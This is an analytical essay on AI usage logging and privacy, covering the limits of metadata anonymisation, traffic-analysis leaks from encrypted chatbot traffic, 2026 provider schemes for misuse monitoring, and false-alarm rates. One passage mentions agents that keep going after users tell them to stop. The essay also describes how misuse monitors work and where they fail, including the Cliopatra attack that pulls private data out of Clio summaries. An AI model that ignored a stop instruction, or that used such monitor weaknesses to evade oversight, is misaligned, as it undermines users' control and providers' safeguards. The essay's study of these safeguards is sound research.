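Governments may want to know how AI affects a whole country as well as what caused a single incident. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that tests before release can't fully predict these wider effects, because they depend on how people use a system. Companies have limited incentives to share what they learn, so the paper recommends that governments collect usage data and connect it to reports of harm. If usage data showed that a few AI systems screened CVs for many employers, for example, a regulator would know where to look for discrimination.

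Most of the suggested data contains no content. It includes usage by industry and region, service downtime, how much applications use tools, and the number of refused requests and closed accounts. A government could analyse these totals without learning anything about the clerk.

The exception is anonymised chat logs, which Stein and colleagues would collect only with users' consent. Researchers could use the logs to study whether models tell people what they want to hear, which totals can't show. They could also study whether people rely on models too much and where safeguards fail.

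Stein and colleagues attach several conditions. Anyone sharing the data should at least follow data protection law, explain the arrangement clearly to users, and make every effort to conceal or remove personal information. As few employees as possible should be able to see the data. Asking for consent may also make the data less representative, since people who know they are sharing their chats may not be typical users. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because colleagues at a firm of 40 people could easily recognise a payroll clerk who was 20 weeks pregnant. The case for collecting statistics is much stronger than the case for collecting conversations.

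### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Blycha and colleagues take two aircraft recorders as their model. The flight data recorder stores state, such as altitude and speed, and the cockpit voice recorder stores content. An incident in July 2017 shows why investigators want both. An Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away.

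The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct the aircraft's path and found several serious safety problems. But the voice recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, so investigators had no direct evidence of what the pilots perceived or how they made their decisions.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, recounts the case in its February 2026 rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*. The NTSB had listed at least 28 events since 2003 in which it lost recordings this way. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. The rule raises the minimum recording from two hours to 25 on newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, with later deadlines for smaller aircraft. Congress has separately required operators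 to refit many existing airliners by 2030.

Pilots objected strongly because they feared that employers would use the recordings to discipline crews, that prosecutors would use them in criminal cases, and that a longer recording would expose conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. Some warned that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations opposed the change outright, according to AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule*, while the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, asked for stronger protection of the data. The union had also fought an earlier Senate bill to let airlines monitor recordings. It warned of a "chilling effect" if managers could judge conversations out of context, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*.

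US law restricts what investigators and courts can do with a cockpit voice recording. The NTSB may not release the audio to the public, although it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. *49 USC 1154* generally stops parties to a lawsuit from demanding the recording or the unpublished transcript, but a judge may allow access to more of the transcript after reviewing it in private. The FAA may not use recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences.

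These limits have a large gap. After an investigation, the recorder goes back to its owner or operator, and the FAA concedes that it has no authority over what happens to the data. The pilots' union raised the same problem in Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*, saying that the law binds the NTSB but doesn't stop airlines or others from disclosing recordings.

Automated cars provide a precedent for keeping a record without recording speech. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a timestamped record of when the system was turned on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. This helps establish whether the driver or the system was driving at the moment of a crash, without a recording of what the driver said.

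Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further by requiring the car to store its satellite position, as well as the time, whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs. Privacy critics objected that the position is unnecessary for deciding who was driving and that a series of positions reveals where the driver has been. They also complained that the law left unclear where the data would be stored and who would be responsible for it.

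### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators in both industries chose what to record based on what they needed to find out. The system's state was enough to show who was driving, but they needed recordings of speech to learn what a crew had understood, and they wrote separate rules about who could obtain those recordings and for what purpose. By analogy, a firm might store prompts for agents whose mistakes could do serious damage, and decide who may read them before anything goes wrong.

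But a cockpit recorder captures a few people at work and overwrites itself. Under a similar 25-hour limit, the clerk's Tuesday question would be gone by Wednesday afternoon. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A large provider handles the conversations of millions of people, and software can search them all. Providers also have reasons to search without an accident, such as detecting misuse spread over many sessions.

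Pilots talk mostly about the flight, while people ask AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Pilots also know where the microphone is and have unions to argue over its use. If they still worry that recording will make them speak less freely on duty, the clerk has more reason to avoid telling an AI system about her pregnancy.

Finally, the NTSB is independent of the airlines, whereas an AI company often holds the logs, investigates its own product and decides what to tell outsiders. Ezell and colleagues note that the company may have little incentive to share its findings, which makes it hard to hold accountable. The clerk would therefore be in a weaker position than the pilots, because her employer or its AI provider would have the recording from the start and an independent investigator might never be involved.

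## What metadata reveals about people

Leaving out content makes incidents harder to explain, and privacy critics argue that it often fails to protect the people who use the system, because a record can omit everything a person wrote and still be about that person. A few details, such as a time and a place, may fit only one person and so identify them in records without names. A pattern of activity may suggest a sensitive fact, such as an illness. Records of who contacted whom may reveal partners, friends and colleagues. At the payroll clerk's firm, a record without a name might fit only her, repeated use of the leave tool might suggest why she wanted leave, and a log of the emails her agent sent might show whom she had told.

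Much of the evidence comes from telephone, location and payment records, which researchers have studied for longer than AI logs.

### Telephone records

When Snowden's disclosures made the NSA's bulk collection of phone records a public controversy, President Obama stressed that the agency was not looking at content. A team at Stanford University tested how much phone metadata reveals without content. *MetaPhone: The sensitivity of telephone metadata* (Mutchler, 2014) reported early results from 546 volunteers, who installed an app that sent the researchers their phone logs and some information from Facebook. The final study, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016), drew on more than 800 volunteers, 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal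 surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

A phone number doesn't include its owner's name, and whether someone can identify the owner depends heavily on how thoroughly they search. In their early work, the researchers checked 33,688 numbers against two public directories, Yelp and Google Places, and identified 18%. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that they later identified 82% by adding Facebook, manual Google searches and a commercial database.

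Many of the numbers were revealing because they belonged to organisations that do only one thing. One volunteer had spoken at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and called the reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another had a long early-morning call with her sister. Two days later she called the local Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care, several times, and she called again over the following weeks. Most people would guess what these conversations were about from the call records alone.

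Inferences from metadata are still guesses. Mutchler reports that the team used public sources to confirm the heart condition and another volunteer's gun ownership. They decided not to contact the woman who had called Planned Parenthood because the matter was too sensitive. Larger checks gave mixed results. The team assumed that volunteers belonged to whichever religion they called most, and was right for 11 of 15. It also inferred volunteers' home cities from the businesses they called, and was right for 57%. Wrong inferences can also do harm, for example if an employee loses a promotion because her manager mistakenly believes she is pregnant.

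Among volunteers who had a partner, over 60% called their partner's number more than any other and over 70% texted it most, according to *MetaPhone* (2013), an earlier report from the project. It was harder to tell whether a volunteer had a partner at all, and the researchers had to train software to do it.

Phone records also involve people who are not under investigation. NSA analysts could start from a suspect's phone and examine the records of anyone within two "hops", meaning the suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. The Stanford team estimated that one starting phone number would expose about 25,000 people. An earlier rule allowed three hops, which gave analysts legal access to the records of most of the US population.

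None of this research tested AI logs, and phone records are a closer comparison for agents with named tools than for general chatbots. People use a chatbot without tools for all kinds of purposes, so the fact that somebody used it reveals little. But if an agent opens a leave record, books an appointment at a clinic and emails the user's sister, the names of the tools and recipients form a pattern much like the ones the Stanford team found.

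### How few details single a person out

The Stanford volunteers had agreed to take part, so the researchers knew whose records they had. Another group of researchers asked how easily someone could find a particular person in records without names. They measured what they call unicity. Take a person's record and pick p points from it at random, such as places and times. Call these points I_p, and let S(I_p) be the set of everyone in the data whose record contains all of them. The person is unique if that set has one member:

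|S(I_p)| = 1

Unicity, written ε_p, is the share of people in the data who are unique given p points.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone location data for 1.5 million people, recorded by the hour and by the nearest antenna. Four of these time-and-place points were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data less precise helped little. Uniqueness declined at roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

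Card payments gave similar results. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data held no names or account numbers, and gave the date of each purchase but not the time. They illustrate the risk with a man called Scott, who visited a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data did both, anyone who knows about those two visits can find all of Scott's other purchases. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people, and knowing the approximate prices made people easier to identify.

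The researchers then made the data coarser, replacing each date with a 15-day window and each shop with a cluster of 350 shops. Four purchases with approximate prices were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were enough for more than 80%. Coarse records therefore protect somebody who appears in them a few times much better than somebody who appears every day, as a regular user of a workplace assistant would.

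The outside facts needed to match a record to a person are sometimes public. In Australia, researchers found a state politician's travel card in a released set of public transport records. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) explains that three of the politician's tweets would have been enough to identify the card.

#### Objections to the numbers

Some privacy researchers consider these findings alarmist. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, argue that a person can be unique in a dataset without being identified. The 1.1 million cardholders were probably only part of their country's population, so somebody outside the data might have made the same four purchases. Even a truly unique record has no name attached until someone links it to another source. In *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification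 with Proper Anonymization"* (2015), they add that an attacker would struggle to collect the dates, places and prices of a stranger's small purchases.

Sánchez and colleagues also blame poor technique for the failure of coarsening. A better-known method, k-anonymity, groups similar records until each is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on the details an attacker might know. An attacker who knows all those details has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right record. They demonstrated this with data on nearly four million hospital admissions in California, with some values filled in artificially. Before grouping, somebody who knew a patient's age, sex, postcode, hospital and a few other details could single out 75% of the records. After grouping, nobody could single out any record with certainty, although the data lost some detail.

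The journal *Science* published this critique in 2016. In *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, de Montjoye and Pentland (2016) objected that the hospital data looked nothing like modern datasets, which hold many facts about each person and on which such methods fail. Their objection is probably more relevant here than the critique, because an agent's log with a line for every tool call is closer to the card payments than to the hospital records, although a weekly summary would be closer to the hospital records.

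A separate dispute is about how much harder it is to single people out in larger datasets. El Emam, another critic, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million, because a larger dataset contains more people with similar habits. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the method behind that estimate on real location data. Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. El Emam's method predicted a drop to 30% among a million people, but the measured figure was about 70%.

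For larger populations, the figures come from a model, which estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. A proof that uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows puts the minimum at 22% with four points and 87% with five. The wide gap between 22% and 93% leaves the exact risk at national scale uncertain, but even 22% is far too high to call the data anonymous.

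Results also depend on how much people use the service. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, and that the figure levelled off near 80% with more points. Only 37% of the city's mobile users were frequent callers, and the rest left fewer traces. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes a way to forecast how well a technique that works in a small experiment will work on a large population.

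Most of the objections are much weaker at the clerk's firm. The log covers all 40 people there, so a line that is unique in the log is unique in the firm. Her colleagues also know one another's jobs, hours and holidays, which a stranger would find hard to learn. If a log includes the user's email address, as Claude Code's does, a colleague only has to infer what that person was doing.

### Chatbot traffic and computing power

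Research shows that the topic of a chatbot conversation can leak even when its words are encrypted. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or timing, so anyone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can record both.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether encrypted traffic was enough to recognise a sensitive subject. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering and prepared 100 wordings of a question about it. They put each wording to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic and tested it on wordings left out of the training data. Their scoring rewarded finding the topic without false alarms,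 with 100% as a perfect score. The software scored above 98% for 17 of the models, but only 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

Sensitive questions would be much rarer in real traffic than in the experiment, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results for 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the software could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. The projection is uncertain because a test with fewer than 12,000 background questions could easily miss a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found a tenth of the target conversations would get ten false alarms for each real one. The experiment also covered only one topic, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

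The researchers tried three fixes: adding random data to each piece, sending several words together, and inserting dummy pieces. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. They also reported the problem to the providers and worked with them on initial countermeasures, so the figures may no longer describe these services.

Later work looked beyond a single topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that traffic revealed the type of task across six categories of prompt. Timing alone identified the right category 55% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing if the categories were equally common. The leak came from the model's answer, so disguising the length of the question would not prevent it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises related studies, including one by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27%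 of chatbot responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Another study identified which agent had produced the traffic, scoring 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

*Detecting Shadow AI* examines how employers can find agents that staff use without permission. It regards traffic analysis as a poor solution because the employer would need equipment on the network and software trained for each agent and provider, and would get only a probable answer that doesn't identify the user. The paper also warns that inferring topics from traffic comes "uncomfortably close" to the content that a governance tool should avoid. A firm could learn roughly what its employees were asking about without storing their prompts or even using a filter to read and label them.

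A typical usage log is much less detailed than this traffic. The clerk's log shows a total of 3,900 tokens but not when each piece of the answer arrived, and nobody could recognise a question about pregnancy from that total. But totals aren't always harmless. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which the length of a model's output helped to reveal the language it was translating into.

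Companies that rent out computing power also hold records without content, because they have to measure how much each customer uses. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, describes how the demands on a data centre vary with the kind of AI work. Training a model draws power in large bursts and creates very heavy network traffic, running a finished model for users draws power more steadily, and analysing data in batches can wait until a convenient time. A computing provider could therefore reasonably guess whether a customer was building a new model or serving an existing one, though Cruzes's comparison is only qualitative and doesn't test such guesses. These records are useful to overseers because they exist even if nobody else keeps a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that computing providers could help to oversee large numbers of agents that users run themselves, without a deployer.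 The records could expose a company's commercial plans, such as the timing of a new model. They reveal little about any one person if thousands of people share the service, but considerably more if the customer is a single researcher.

### From 40 people to one

Suppose the clerk's firm removes names and account identifiers from its log and keeps only the tool, the hour and the user's department. A curious colleague could still work out who the user was from this line: "6 October 2026, 14:00–15:00. Tool: leave-records. Department: finance."

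1. The firm has 40 employees, and all of them use the assistant.
2. So far, the firm has given 12 of them access to the leave tool.
3. Three of those 12 work in finance.
4. One of the three doesn't work on Tuesdays, and the shared calendar shows that another was giving a presentation at the time. Only the clerk is left.

The colleague can use the log and the firm's list of permissions to narrow 40 people to three, then identify the clerk from ordinary office knowledge. The colleague still doesn't know that the clerk is pregnant, because she may have been dealing with somebody else's leave. Inferring the pregnancy would take more evidence, such as several uses of the leave tool in weeks when her calendar also shows hospital appointments.

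The firm could make the line less precise. In this example, nine of the 12 people with the tool are office staff, including the three in finance. Eight of the nine worked that Tuesday, and six of those eight were free between 14:00 and 15:00. The table shows how many people would fit each version of the line and what someone overseeing the system would lose.

| Time recorded | Group recorded | People who fit | Cost to the overseer |
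|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | Finance | 1 | None |
| Day | Finance | 2 | Cannot match the line to an incident at a known time |
| Week | Finance | 3 | Cannot tell whether the use came before or after a change to the system that week |
| Hour | Office staff | 6 | Cannot tell which department's permissions to check |
| Day | Office staff | 8 | Cannot match the time or find the department |

In this example, a broader role label protects the clerk better than a less precise time. It may also remove less of the information the overseer needs. After an accident such as the misdirected email, the hour would help an investigator find the right run, but the clerk's department might not matter.

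The firm could also set a minimum group size and keep a line only if at least five people fit it. The last two versions in the table would pass, and a colleague with no other information would have a one in six or one in eight chance of guessing the right person. The firm would have to broaden or delete the others. This rule works worst for rare events, because a tool that only two people use would disappear from the log, even if one of them was misusing it.

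Group sizes can also be misleading, because k-anonymity protects people only against the facts its designer thought an attacker might have. Software counting the people who fit the original line would find three, since its data would show who worked in finance and had the tool but not who was giving a presentation. If the minimum group size were three, the line would pass and the colleague could still identify the clerk.

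A group also gives its members little privacy if they all share the same secret. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* notes that if all the travel records that might be a person's include the same sensitive journey, an observer learns about the journey without knowing which record is theirs. Similarly, if a line about a tool used only to arrange one's own sick leave could refer to any of five employees, and all five used it that week, a colleague would learn something about each of them. Sánchez and colleagues point to extensions of k-anonymity that address this by ensuring some variety within each group.

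A final difficulty is that lines accumulate. Suppose the firm records only the day and "office staff", but gives each user a permanent code so that it can follow problems over time. Eight people, including the clerk, fit the clerk's code on 6 October. Each further day on which the code appears might rule out a quarter of the remaining others, because they were on holiday or didn't work that day. At that rate, fewer than one of the other seven would remain on average after seven more days. The ten card purchases identified people from coarse data in much the same way.

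### Records that cannot support these inferences

The permanent code is also the weak point in the critics' case, because their strongest evidence depends on something like it. The Stanford team had months of calls grouped by volunteer. In the card data, someone who knew four of Scott's purchases could find the rest only because a code connected them. Without the code, they could find those four purchases but would learn almost nothing new. To learn about somebody from metadata, an observer generally needs records that concern individuals, are detailed enough to tell them apart, and can be linked to each other or to outside facts.

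Reilly's register provides none of these in normal use. In the notation of the location studies, p is zero for the clerk, so everyone in the firm fits. Apart from the rare cases already discussed, the telephone and card studies give no reason to think that such a register exposes its users. Critics who cite those studies against every kind of AI log are applying evidence about personal records to records about machines.

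The same evidence counts strongly against the claim that run events and usage metadata are harmless because they contain no text. These logs are usually detailed, about individuals, and linked by an account or session. A firm can weaken the link by giving each session a new random code and storing the key elsewhere. That would make it much harder to profile the clerk from her sessions, but also harder to notice an employee extracting customer data a little at a time over several weeks.

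## Content read by software, with only alerts passed on

AI providers, like the clerk's firm, have trouble noticing people who misuse a system a little at a time. Usage metadata does not help much, because an attacker and a security engineer may use the same tools for the same number of minutes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both settled on a compromise in which software reads the prompts and answers, and the provider's staff receive only a derived signal, such as "possible cyber misuse, high severity". This case is the hardest for both sides of the dispute, because the software reads everything the payroll clerk wrote but probably no person ever sees any of it.

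### Misuse spread over many sessions

Filters that check one exchange at a time miss some of the most serious misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from someone defending the company, but together they may suggest that the person is preparing an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers divided tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from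 one session to the next.

The software also looks for agents that misbehave although the user meant no harm, for instance by carrying on after the user has told them to stop. Here the provider can fairly say that it is checking the machine rather than the user. That is harder to say when the software looks for stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports thefts of business customers' credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. To notice an intruder in a clerk's account, the software needs some idea of how that clerk normally behaves.

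Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information over time. That information need not be the text, since the software could score each session and keep only the scores. But a score measures only what its designers thought to look for, so when a new kind of attack is discovered, nobody can go back and look for earlier examples. Keeping the text makes that search possible, and providers and their customers came into conflict over whether to do so.

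### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses using these models had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company that provided their access, keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic said that by default none of its staff could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as when software had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Conversations were deleted automatically after 30 days unless the software had flagged them or the law required Anthropic to keep them.

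The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention. Anthropic already kept the conversations of consumers and of businesses using Cowork on standard terms. If the clerk's firm was one of those businesses, the change did not affect her, because Anthropic was already keeping her prompts before the dispute began.

Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which would let business customers keep zero data retention while software looked for patterns across their sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company would receive only a narrow signal about the type of activity involved, and that its staff would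 have no access to the content even when the software flagged it.

Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers could store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and Anthropic's software would send its alerts to them. Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules strictly limit who may see certain information. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could return to zero data retention for the Fable models.

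This did not satisfy some large companies, which were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of Anthropic's model, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported on 14 September. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable promise that no data would be retained before it would offer the model through its own products, according to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*. The chipmaker Nvidia limited the model to less sensitive tasks. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, barred staff from using it for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. Infobae's *Nvidia, Palantir y más empresas le están cerrando la puerta* (2026) adds that Booz Allen feared the model might absorb its systems' underlying code.

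Palantir's insistence on "irrevocable" makes sense because Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the restored zero data retention as temporary and says that Anthropic may modify or withdraw it. Some customers also worried about what the provider would still collect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, the telecoms company C Spire had contracts that barred Anthropic and OpenAI from training on its data but let them collect technical usage data. C Spire believed this data included which applications the models were connected to, and found neither company's explanation clear.

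Several security specialists thought the objections were overblown. In Global Security Mag, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared them to the early outcry over cloud computing and pointed out that companies already keep logs of their email and databases. Strand argued that anyone with truly sensitive data could run an open-weight model on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs predicted that customers would get used to 30-day retention and saw little advantage for providers in offering true zero retention. Swift was partly right, since retention is now the norm for Anthropic's strongest models, but customers can now store the data themselves.

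Almost all of these objections were about trade secrets. Palantir and Nvidia were negotiating over their code, supply chains and clients, and the people typing the prompts took no part. A settlement that keeps a company's secrets from its AI provider may not protect employees from monitoring by the company itself.

### Where the schemes stand

Both alternatives have since launched, at least in part. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November for eligible customers, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September but does not seem to have published one, and late-November coverage of the product mentions none. Outsiders therefore have only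 a general description of how the system works.

| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's systems | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
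| What the provider receives | The content | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| How long the content lasts | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | OpenAI has announced no period | 30 days |
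| Which customers are excluded | None, though it changed nothing for those whose data Anthropic already kept | Users of consumer ChatGPT plans | Consumers and businesses that do not qualify |

When OpenAI previewed its scheme, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. By November that difference had largely disappeared. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute sessions. Both the customer and Anthropic get an alert if it finds a problem, but Anthropic can't open the related data.

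"Zero data retention" is now narrower than it sounds. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) points out that a record still exists, but a different party keeps it. That record can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. Anthropic's scheme also doesn't automatically cover files that customers upload separately, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires providers to report such material.

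### What the keys protect

Encryption makes stored text unreadable without a key, and OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's key. But the scanning software has to read the text, so at some point it must work on a decrypted copy. Encryption keeps engineers at the provider from reading the clerk's prompts, but her privacy also depends on what the software looks for, what it sends out and who can change it.

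Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a customer that holds the key can replace it, check when it was used, and cut off Anthropic's access. But the customer can't use the key to find out how many categories of misuse the scanner reports.

Confidential computing could answer part of that question. The provider runs its software in an isolated part of the hardware, and the hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, containing a hash of the program. The customer can check the attestation before releasing any data. On 25 November OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which applies the technique to the model itself, so that prompts stay hidden from the company while the model processes them. The protection is only as good as the hardware's attestation, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*.

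Even a perfect attestation proves only which program is running. Someone still has to check whether the program does what the provider promised, and check again after every update. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, includes software updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. An update could add a new category of alert without moving any stored prompts or changing any row of the table above.

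### A thousand false alarms

Alerts create pressure for somebody to read the content, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software checks a million sessions, of which ten involve serious misuse. It finds all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

false alarms = (1,000,000 − 10) × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

A detector that correctly clears 99.9% of innocent sessions is therefore wrong about 99% of the sessions it flags. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

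The provider could set a stricter threshold or have a second program recheck each alert. Both help but may miss real cases, as these figures, also invented, illustrate.

| Method | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Stricter threshold, 0.01% false alarms | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| One check, then a second that removes 95% of false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% |

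Even in the last row, most of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. A provider would lose customers if it suspended them all and miss the attacks if it ignored the alerts, so it needs to tell the cases apart, and the obvious way is to read what people wrote. One reviewer spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,010 alerts in the first row would need more than six working weeks. Anthropic concedes that human reviewers remain useful even as the software improves, because they can separate real misuse from false alarms.

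When the software checks for patterns across sessions, each false alarm exposes more content. If it flags a pattern over 20 sessions, a reviewer may have to open all 20 to understand it. A thousand such false alarms could expose 20,000 innocent sessions to a human reader, or 2% of the total.

Under the new schemes, the provider's staff can't do this reading. A provider that receives only "cyber misuse, high severity" can count alerts, compare accounts and decide whether to restrict one, but it can't check whether the software was right. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI says customers may share relevant information if they want to appeal. Sharing is optional, but a firm that has lost access to software it depends on will probably hand over the transcripts.

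The customer is a better judge than the provider of what its own staff were trying to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to supply the reviewers. The customer may be the wrong judge if it is behind the misuse, since it would be reporting to the provider on its own conduct. The arrangement better suits Anthropic's examples of stolen credentials, where the customer is a victim and wants to find the intruder.

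The change of reviewer can make matters worse for employees. Suppose the clerk worries about who has seen her leave record. She asks the agent one day which colleagues can open it, and the next day whether the system notifies anybody when someone looks. Software comparing the two sessions might reasonably flag her as someone planning to snoop. Under Anthropic's June policy, the reviewer would be a stranger she would probably never meet. Under the newer schemes, it might be the colleague who looks after the firm's software, who would open the sessions to clear her name and learn that she was pregnant.

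It is not entirely clear how the colleague would get at the text. Abdullahi writes that each "Safety Case", as Anthropic calls its alerts, lists the identifiers of the flagged transcripts and that the customer's security team reviews them. But according to Exame, the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Reviewers would therefore need either a special route to the flagged transcripts or a separate log kept by the customer. If they need a separate log, the scheme gives employers a reason to keep a readable copy, even though it was meant to reduce the number of copies.

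### Summaries of many conversations

Providers also use software to learn how people use AI in general, and here nobody needs to see an individual case. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio*, works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts a few features, such as the task the user wanted help with.
2. Other software groups conversations with similar features.
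3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person.

An analyst then sees that many people asked for help with, say, parental leave, but not what any of them wrote. In a test on synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed how common each topic was with 94% accuracy. Clio could supply some of the usage data that Stein and colleagues want governments to collect.

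Clio's summaries can also be a first step towards finding individuals. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. It removed the accounts because the pattern across them broke the rules, even though no single conversation did. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists a related method, hierarchical summarisation, which combines summaries of many interactions to find large-scale harms such as influence operations.

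Clio protects privacy with several imperfect filters, each meant to catch what the others miss. *Cliopatra* (2026), by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, tests whether an attacker can get past all of them. The attacker plants invented chats designed to be grouped with the target's conversation, so that the published summary reveals the target's details. A minimum group size offers little protection if most of the chats in the group are the attacker's. In tests on synthetic medical conversations, an attacker who knew only the target's basic demographics and one symptom extracted the medical history in 39% of cases. The rate came close to 100% with some other models and an attacker who knew more. The model meant to check the summaries for private details missed major leaks.

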